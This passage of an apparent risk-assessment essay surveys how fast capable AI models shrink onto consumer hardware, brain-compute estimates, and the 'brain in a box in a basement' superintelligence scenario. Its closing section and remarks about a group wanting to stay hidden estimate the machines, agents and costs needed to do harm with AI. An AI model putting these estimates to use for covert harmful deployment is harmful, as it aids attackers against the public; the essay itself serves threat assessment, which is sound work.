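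Puri's paper is from January 2026, but its data are probably older. Epoch AI used what appears to be the same leaderboard and notes that it closed in February 2025. The "past year" in which models shrank tenfold would then be roughly 2024. That leaves out nearly all the small reasoning models of 2025 and everything from 2026, so the result can't show whether the shrinking has since sped up or slowed down. The tenfold figure is also for modest scores, well below the 52 per cent averaged by the best model on the leaderboard.

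The method also has a weakness, because the leaderboard includes only the models people choose to submit, and many of these are fine-tuned versions of a few popular small models. A rush of such versions would lower the size Puri measured even if nobody had found a better way to build a small model. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have fitted their models to the tests.

Prices suggest a slower rate. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 in early 2023, and about a fifteenth of that for GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many benchmarks. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so the price of roughly the same ability fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Competition and better chips also lower prices, so the models themselves may have shrunk more slowly.

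### Why smaller models keep getting better

Better training methods are the most studied cause. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast they reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Epoch AI found that this computation halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it falls by a factor of about three each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about four.

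These rates apply to training, and the size of the model falls more slowly. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Developers who want the best result from a fixed amount of computation increase model size and the amount of training text in about the same proportion, so computation grows with the square of model size. A threefold saving in computation therefore makes the model only about 1.7 times smaller (the square root of 3). Developers can shrink the model further by training it on far more text. Training then takes more computation, but each later use takes less, which suits anyone who expects to run the model a lot.

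Much of the progress comes from the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than the other estimates. The small scale of the experiment may explain the difference, since many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A small group that trained its own model would miss some of those gains, but it would get them by downloading a model that a large company had trained.

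Distillation transfers a large model's abilities to a small one more directly. The developer gives the large "teacher" model many problems and trains the small "student" on its answers, often including the steps that led to them. The student can then imitate a method of solving a problem instead of having to discover one. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.

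Epoch's data include an example. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025, a model of the same family and size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored 62 per cent and needed no more memory. Four months later, DeepSeek's distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61 per cent and matched the larger distilled model on MMLU-Pro. This fourfold reduction in size in four months is faster than Puri's trend, but it is one favourable case.

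Quantizing a model's weights from 16 bits to about 4.5 cuts the memory they need by a factor of 3.6, but a model already stored at 4 bits can't be shrunk much further this way. Puri counted model sizes at 16 bits, so this one-off saving comes on top of the tenfold trend, but Epoch's comparison already includes it.

A small model can do better by reasoning for longer, without having more weights. It learns to work through intermediate steps and check them by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored 56 per cent on GPQA-Diamond two months after the ordinary model of the same size scored 47. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a larger example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after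 their first stage of training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The drawback is slower answers. At the 60 tokens per second estimated earlier for a gaming PC, a 20,000-token answer takes five and a half minutes and uses about a cent's worth of electricity, so time is the main constraint. Epoch found that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year.

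Hardware has improved more slowly than software. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in computation per watt, which means it doubles about every eighteen months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference can speed up by much more than a chip's raw FLOP/s would suggest, which makes sense given how much inference depends on memory bandwidth. But neither greater efficiency nor faster inference makes a model fit into less memory. The memory of the largest gaming card has grown by only a third since 2020, so almost all the progress in fitting abilities onto one card has come from improvements in the models.

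### How the gains multiply

Independent gains and losses in efficiency multiply. If a model of a given ability becomes ten times smaller and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt, each token takes about a sixteenth of the energy. But if the smaller model's answers must be five times as long to reach the same quality, the energy per answer falls only by a factor of 3.2.

The wait for a large model's abilities to fit on a smaller machine depends on the ratio of the two memories and the yearly rate of shrinking:

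years = log(memory needed now ÷ memory available) ÷ log(yearly shrinkage)

An eight-chip H100 server has 20 times as much memory as an RTX 5090. The table shows how long it would take before a model that fits on the card could match the abilities of one that fills the server, assuming card memory doesn't grow and working memory shrinks along with the weights. If the server's model is stored at 16 bits per weight, quantization can shrink it immediately, and the memory needed would then have to fall by a further factor of 5.6.

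| Yearly reduction in size | Basis | Model now at 16 bits | Model now at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Puri's leaderboard trend | 9 months | 16 months |
| 3 times | Slightly slower than the fall in OpenAI's prices | 19 months | 33 months |
| 1.7 times | Better training methods alone | 38 months | 65 months |

A trillion-parameter model such as Mistral Large 4 fills the server when stored at 4 bits per parameter. A gaming card could run an equally capable model in spring 2028 at the fastest rate, in autumn 2029 at the middle rate, and in 2032 at the slowest. The power needed would fall from about 10 kilowatts to less than one.

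Even the fastest rate implies a longer lag than Epoch's 6 to 12 months. Open models of any size are already about four months behind the frontier, and shrinking one to fit a single card would take another 16 months, putting it 20 months behind. Several things could explain the mismatch. The leading models of 2024 and 2025 may have been smaller than a trillion parameters. Distillation may have shrunk models faster than Puri's data show, since those data probably end just as the first distilled reasoning models appeared. Small models may also do better on tests than in practical use, in which case the practical lag is closer to 20 months. For a broad range of work, a lag of one to two years seems safer to plan for than six months.

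### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence for faster progress in 2026 concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure it by the loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(average of log p)

A model's loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

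In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

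The sharp bend may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that METR also saw Anthropic's loss fall faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the earlier years. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this himself.

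General ability has not shown the same bend. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching bend in Epoch's capabilities index or in METR's own index. One reason is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

Progress in general ability did speed up earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found the speed-up on three of four measures, at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models write long chains of reasoning. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. A small group with one slow machine is in a somewhat similar position, since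 it can't practically run thousands of attempts either.

Whether the lower loss helps small machines depends on why it fell. If OpenAI trained larger models, the new abilities need more hardware to run. If it found better methods or data, other developers could eventually use them to improve models of any size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the loss figures are weak evidence that the hardware needed for a given ability is now shrinking faster. The stronger reason to expect faster shrinking is Pachocki's forecast, reported by overfeed.news, that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

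### Where the trend may mislead

A small model that matches a larger one's test score may not be able to do the same job. Long tasks are the hardest, because mistakes accumulate. A short test would hardly distinguish a model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time from one that does so 99 per cent of the time. But if neither can repair its errors, the first will complete a 200-step task 82 per cent of the time and the second only 13 per cent.

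Even leading models do worse in practice than on tests. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by AI agents that passed the automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times the recorded ones. Small models are unlikely to do better. But an attacker can sometimes tolerate failures that a software company can't, especially if failed attempts cost little and go unnoticed.

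Small models also have less room for facts. At the same precision, the file of a 32-billion-parameter model is about a twentieth the size of GLM-5.2's. Reasoning skill seems to compress better than rare knowledge. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan scored 61 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, but on the broader MMLU-Pro it scored 52 per cent and the DeepSeek model scored 74. However, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student also scored 74 on MMLU-Pro, and the comparison is rough because the scores come from different testers. A model can also look up facts in documents on a cheap disk, but this helps less with the practical judgement that specialists gain from experience and seldom write down.

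Higher prices have cancelled some of the savings. The price of an RTX 5090 roughly doubled in the year after Epoch's comparison. If the memory needed for a given ability fell tenfold in that year, the hardware cost fell to about a fifth of what it had been. If the memory fell only threefold, the cost fell to about two-thirds. Owners of older cards are unaffected, since they can download a better model.

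Withholding the leading models could slow the trend more than expensive memory does, because developers need a model's answers to distil it. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that, as Mowshowitz notes, is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2. If companies keep such models to themselves, small models will have to learn from weaker teachers. The published lags will then also understate the distance to the real frontier, because they compare only models that outsiders can test. Withholding has no effect on abilities that open-weight models already have, since anyone with a copy of a trillion-parameter open model and enough hardware to run it can use it as a teacher.

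## How little hardware human-level AI could need

Models can't keep shrinking tenfold a year for ever, but the trends don't show where the shrinking will stop. The best evidence about that is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, less than 3 per cent of what the gaming PC draws at full load. Demanding tasks use only about 5 per cent more energy than rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

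Nothing in physics prevents a small, low-powered object from thinking as well as a person. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that the brain does about 10^16 calculations per second on 10 watts, and concludes that no physical law prevents a mass-market device from matching that speed. It is harder to say whether computers people already own could match the brain. That depends on how much computation the brain does and how much information it has to keep readily available.

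### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the question to more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His main method counts the signals that pass between brain cells. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it can influence other neurons. The amount of computation is then a simple product:

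FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. One FLOP is enough for a simple model of how a spike through one synapse affects the receiving neuron, and he allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also includes the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Allowing between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons gives the same range.

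Carlsmith checked the result by scaling up from a task that computers can already do. One image-recognition network needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that people can recognise. The figure for the whole brain depends on what share of the brain does this task and how far the network falls short of a person. Carlsmith calls his numbers for both "very made-up", and they give between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Similar calculations based on the retina give between 10^12 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

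Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21. The sceptical paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats those two numbers as the ends of his range. That range leaves out the lower half of the estimates he finds most plausible.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) assumes that current hardware does 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a system running at 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of one H100, needs about 1 kilowatt, and one running at 10^17 FLOP/s needs about 100 kilowatts.

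Carlsmith stresses that his estimate of how much computing power is enough may be far above the minimum. Someone who knows of only one brick bridge can count its bricks and be confident that that many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. His estimate could also understate the hardware needed, because he assumes that the computer has plenty of fast memory. He therefore warns that his figures can't be used to work out which real machine would match a brain. This matters a great deal here, since memory usually limits running a model more than processing speed does.

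### The case for one gaming PC

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) does include memory, and still concludes that very little hardware would be needed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, requires it to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He considers the hardware needed to run such a system about three years after the method becomes widely known. He was 75 per cent confident that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 card, would run it at human speed or faster. He was 85 per cent confident that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

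He estimates the computation with Carlsmith's formula and argues for the lower inputs: 10^14 synapses, a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1, and one FLOP per spike. He thinks the true requirement is lower still, because programmers who understood the brain's method would not have to imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. A note he added in 2025 gives another example. A program that perfectly reproduced the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console, struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC with a clock speed a thousand times the console's, but rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs.

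Byrnes would cut the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, though he admits he doesn't justify the number. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very generous upper bound. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

More surprisingly, he estimates that the brain stores 10 GB or less, though its 100 trillion synapses might suggest many terabytes. He starts from GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. He guesses that it would compress to about 100 GB and still contain a hundred times as much knowledge as any person has about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of that kind would then take about 1 GB. Roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, deals with such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about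 10 GB, and he thinks that rate is probably too high.

An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. People also don't seem to search their whole memory for every thought. They often need a hint to recall something they know well, which suggests that most stored knowledge is not in use at any given moment.

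The comparison with GPT-3 is the weakest step. One reader objected in the comments that it assumes the conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already has enough capacity for human-level language, which was the hardest part of the question.

### What changed when the memory estimate grew

Another reader pointed to Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculates that this much English text would take about 3 GB with good compression, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. In June 2024, Byrnes called his 10 GB limit "pretty shaky" and replaced it with 100 GB.

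With 100 GB to read, ten times as much, the card can go through all of it only 10 times a second. That might still be enough, because Byrnes guesses elsewhere in the post that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds, which leaves time for three complete readings. Memory capacity is the bigger problem. An RTX 4090 has only 24 GB, so holding 100 GB would take five cards.

Byrnes nevertheless kept both his probabilities. He had already left room for an error of this size, and he thinks much of the brain's capacity goes to storing a huge number of unlikely guesses about the world in case one turns out to be right. He estimates that these guesses matter in less than 1 per cent of the brain's activity, so a computer could work from a much smaller store the rest of the time. If memory did become a bottleneck, he expects researchers would have many ways around it.

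These reasons address the worry about speed better than the worry about capacity. But his claim was about a whole gaming PC, which can have 128 GB of ordinary memory in addition to the graphics card's own. Ordinary memory is much slower, but that matters less if most of the model's knowledge is unused at any given moment, as with Qwen4's look-up table. The correction is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that one card is enough than to the idea that one PC is.

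### The case for hundreds of GPUs

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in graphics processors and neuroscience, thinks Byrnes underestimates memory by a much larger factor. Byrnes reports that Cannell expected training an AGI to take about 1,000 GPUs instead of one, because of memory, not arithmetic. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) accepts that the brain does only about 10^14 operations per second, but estimates its memory capacity at 10 TB. A high-end GPU of the time had about 100 GB and could do roughly 10^12 memory operations per second, so matching the brain on either measure would take about a hundred GPUs.

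According to a comment under Byrnes's post, the brain's operations suit a GPU badly because most pairs of neurons aren't connected and few neurons fire at any moment. A GPU gets its speed from multiplying large, full tables of numbers, so it would spend most of its time multiplying by zero and would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain. If it skipped the zeros, it would have to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation, or 10^14 bytes per second, which is a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can read.

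On this view, the fact that the brain stores little information doesn't show that human-level AI could run on little hardware, because fast circuits are seldom compact. In the comment's example, a small neural network can store a whole three-dimensional scene, but the computer has to use every weight to work out what is at a single point. A much larger index would let it look up the point in a few steps. If the brain is like the index, squeezing its knowledge into 10 GB would make every thought take far more computation.

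Byrnes replies that if all those synapses made the brain faster, it should get more thinking out of each operation than a language model does. He roughly estimates that GPT-3 gets about ten times more out of each operation than the brain's language areas do. The commenter calculates that the two are about equal, and argues that the brain's real advantage is learning from perhaps a hundredth of the training data. Neither calculation shows that the extra synapses save the brain much computation.

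A computer engineer who works on AI chips gave the most concrete estimate in the same discussion. The engineer assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, for a total of 68 TB of memory. Updating every connection a thousand times a second takes 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second. Seventeen H100s could do that at peak speed, and the engineer allowed 48 to be safe. But 48 cards have only about a twentieth of the memory needed, so the final count was 960 A100s, the generation before the H100. At $25,000 each, these would have cost $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with everything else needed to run them. Today, about thirty eight-chip B300 servers would provide as much memory.

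Byrnes objected that software doesn't need one virtual neuron for each real one. For example, the cortex has groups of about a hundred closely linked neurons, and a programmer who knew what such a group did could replace it with something simpler. The engineer agreed that researchers would probably find a better design and that 68 TB was not a firm requirement, but still doubted that one RTX 4090 could be enough.

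Forecasters also expected much larger machines. On the prediction website Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people was that AI at human parity would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated. That is about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound. Byrnes suspects that many of them imagined a scaled-up version of existing methods, and he notes that their definition of human parity was much less demanding than his. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, reached a similar figure from biology. He allowed 1,000 operations per second for every synapse, or 10^17 for the whole brain.

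| Estimate | Operations per second | Memory | Hardware | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Under 10^14 | Under 10 GB, later under 100 GB | One gaming PC | Under 1 kilowatt |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 probably enough | No estimate | One H100, if memory allows | About 1 kilowatt |
| Cannell | 10^14, or 10^16 on a GPU | 10 TB | 100 to 1,000 GPUs | Roughly 100 kilowatts to 1 megawatt |
| The chip engineer | 6.8 × 10^16 | 68 TB | 960 A100s | About 400 kilowatts for the chips alone |
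| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | No estimate | 300 H100s | About 300 kilowatts |

Estimates range from a machine that fits under a desk to a few shipping containers of equipment. Even the largest of these would be far smaller than the data centres used to train today's leading models.

Current language models provide a test that wasn't available in 2023. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about 10 tokens per second. At that speed, GLM-5.2 needs less than a hundredth of the computation Byrnes allows. But its weights take up 372 GB at 4 bits each, which is nearly four times Byrnes's corrected limit for the brain and less than 4% of Cannell's 10 TB.

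The comparison favours Byrnes on computation, although GLM-5.2 is less capable than von Neumann was, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to reach an idea that a person has in a few seconds. It favours Cannell on which resource runs out first, but counting synapses seems to overstate the memory requirement by a factor of ten or more, at least for work that models like GLM-5.2 can already do.

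### A home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, has made a far lower guess. Byrnes quotes him as saying that he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982.

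Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim, and he relayed an objection to the second. The objection is that a human-like mind has to process what it sees, which takes at least a few operations per pixel of every video frame. Even low-resolution video, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 frames a second, has more than 7 million pixels per second. A 286 typically ran at 6 to 12 million clock cycles per second, and most instructions took several cycles.

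This objection isn't decisive, since blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes's own objection, about memory, is harder to answer. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, and he doubts that this can hold enough knowledge to do what people do in such a complicated world. Many home computers of 1995 had no more memory than that, although their hard disks held several hundred megabytes.

Some tasks that seem to need a whole human mind need very little hardware. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, said in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain could play chess better than any person. Byrnes thinks this is plausible, because a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can do it and a honeybee has around a billion synapses. Christiano expected science to make better use of a brain than chess does, but was unsure how much better.

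### What the Landauer limit shows

Arguments about minimum hardware often appeal to a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. On 20 watts, the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Ordinary arithmetic erases many bits at each step, so the limit on operations is lower. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 10^21 8-bit operations per second, or 10^19 with current multiplier circuits.

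The limit caps how much conventional computing a given amount of power can do, but it doesn't show how much computing the brain does or intelligence requires. Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre uses energy to carry a signal without erasing any information, so high energy use need not mean a lot of computation. In theory, reversible computers could do very long calculations while erasing almost no information, although nobody has built a practical one.

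Sandberg (2016) warned in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that assuming a number of operations and calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is an example. It puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and assumes 128 erased bits per operation, which gives a minimum power of 2.37 watts. Since it attributes about 3 watts of the brain's consumption to computing and communication, it concludes that the brain is within a factor of 1.26 of the Landauer limit. With Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s, the same formula gives 38 millionths of a watt, which would put the brain far from the limit.

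Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about how much room for improvement the limit leaves. Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* and later posts that the brain is close to as efficient as any practical conventional computer could be, because its synapses do more than flip single bits and its long connections also use energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes his analysis. The disagreement hardly matters for a group that wants to stay hidden, since a machine drawing 20 watts would be impossible to notice on an electricity bill.

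Real chips use far more energy than the limit, both to do arithmetic and to move data. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), one 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 150 femtojoules, some 50 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, roughly 500 times as much as the arithmetic. The brain avoids much of the energy use of moving data because its synapses both store information and compute with it.

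Even so, the gap in electricity is smaller than these numbers suggest. At 10 tokens per second, the brain uses 2 joules per token. The gaming PC running a 32-billion-parameter model uses 12, though the quality of the thinking is far from equal. Byrnes notes in the comments that electricity for a computer needing 1,000 times the brain's power would cost only $2 an hour. That computer would draw 20 kilowatts, as much as two eight-chip servers.

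### Training in a basement

All these estimates are for running a system that someone has already trained. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, extends his claim to training. He defends much of an old scenario called "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with modest hardware builds a system that quickly goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning much better than people at nearly everything. He expects such a system to come from a method nobody has discovered yet, probably in 5 to 25 years. Once the method does anything impressive, he thinks the remaining research might take zero to 30 person-years.

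His main evidence is again the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layered structure, and the human genome is too small to contain a very complicated design. Yet people with brains of this design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. People also need little computation to learn, compared with AI systems. He noted in 2023 that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much thinking as a year of the engineer's work. At his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, those 20 years take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/300 of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

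Byrnes predicts that the new method will need a thousand times less training computation than GPT-4 did, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s. Ten running at peak speed would finish in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he suggests. He also says that training on a single gaming card might take many months, but an RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for 2 × 10^22 FLOP. For that card to finish in six months, the method would have to need about 15,000 times less computation than GPT-4's training.

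Cannell expects training a human-level system to take between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and even the lower figure would take ten H100s three years. He also doubts that a discovery will suddenly reduce the computation needed. Evolution arrived at similar brains in several separate lineages, and AI researchers have since arrived at similar methods. He compares this with video games, where programmers quickly learned to use nearly the full capability of each new generation of hardware.

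In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a new method is possible but expects its first versions to be inefficient and to work only on very large clusters. Developers could combine these versions with language models. He therefore expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He cites Go, where he estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computation.

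Evolution gives another reason to expect warning. It works through small changes that are each useful, so partial copies of the brain's method should also be useful and attract attention. Another reader answered that the modern steam engine also developed in small steps, but someone copying one might see nothing move until the last part was in place. The analogy is fair, though an engineer would recognise some of the parts before the engine worked.

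People also disagree about what to compare training with. One commenter estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 in 2030. If a lifetime's computation is the right comparison, a small laboratory can afford to experiment at that scale. Another reader asks why the comparison shouldn't be closer to the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a newborn's brain. Researchers who have to rediscover what evolution built in will need many training runs, even if the final one is cheap.

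One commenter estimates about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group has built powerful AI. This estimate excludes a slower rise. It also excludes what seems a much more likely case, in which a large company discovers the method and small groups copy it later.

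### What the results of 2026 imply

The scenario depends on the premise that language models lack something essential, which Byrnes calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". In his view, they get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, so they quickly reach the level of existing knowledge and then struggle to go beyond it. Children don't have this limit. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created a new sign language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not create a language.

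In 2025, Byrnes compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize. Nobody had found a proof, he wrote, but it might turn out to be simple. AI models have since begun to produce original mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by the start of the year, shock at AI's power had turned into something like wonder. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions.

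New proofs by AI models are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't go beyond existing human knowledge, because the models had no text containing those proofs to imitate. The proofs also meet a test that Byrnes himself proposed in 2023, when he wrote that the ability people had and AI lacked was "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out".

His premise could still be partly right, since mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. Software can check many proofs, so training can reward correct reasoning without human examples. There is no such check for his other test, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He also thinks that a real AGI must keep updating its weights as it works, which language models generally don't do after training. In July 2026, he added a note saying he still thinks brain-like AI would not need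 the long series of efficiency improvements seen in language models.

If language models can reach human level by themselves, there is less reason to expect a sudden fall in hardware needs. Human-level AI would first run on large servers, then reach gaming PCs over several years as models shrank at roughly the rates already measured. The brain would still be evidence that human-level intelligence can run on little power, since it uses only 20 watts.

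The same results also make it more likely that someone will find a much more efficient method. Language models now do original research, which makes it hard to defend Byrnes's expectation that they would help with that search only in the way search engines and programming tools do. The companies with the strongest models would probably find the method first, and a small group would have to wait until it was published or leaked.

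## How much hardware different kinds of harm would take

To do harm with AI, a group needs a model that is good enough for the job, enough copies of it and enough time. Copies and time are interchangeable up to a point, since two copies write as much in one day as one copy writes in two days. Neither easily makes up for a lack of ability, though both allow more attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95 per cent. More attempts don't help if the model can't do the job at all, and they help little if the group can't tell which attempt worked.

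### From tokens to machines

The number of machines follows from the amount of text they have to write:

machines = total tokens ÷ (seconds available × tokens per second per machine)

Writing a billion tokens in a week, for example, takes about 1,650 tokens per second. That requires 28 of the gaming PCs described earlier if each writes one answer at a time, and far fewer if each writes many at once. For agents that run all day, it is simpler to divide the number of agents by the number each chip can serve. Either way, the group needs at least enough chips to hold the model's weights.

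Two sets of measurements give realistic speeds. The first is from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis and covers gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2025. *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. That figure includes the text the model reads, which in this test is eight times as long as the text it writes. The output alone is about 1,000 tokens per second, enough for 20 users.

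The second set covers agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns, including the pauses while the agent waits for its tools. The benchmark measures how many sessions a system can serve at once without falling below a minimum speed, which was 20 tokens per second according to Artificial Analysis, or 30 according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300, a much newer chip that it sells in racks of 72.

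| Agents | Model and chip | Chips | Power before cooling | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-oss-120b, H100 | 1 | 1.3 kW | $2,900 |
| 1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | 8 | 10 kW | $23,000 |
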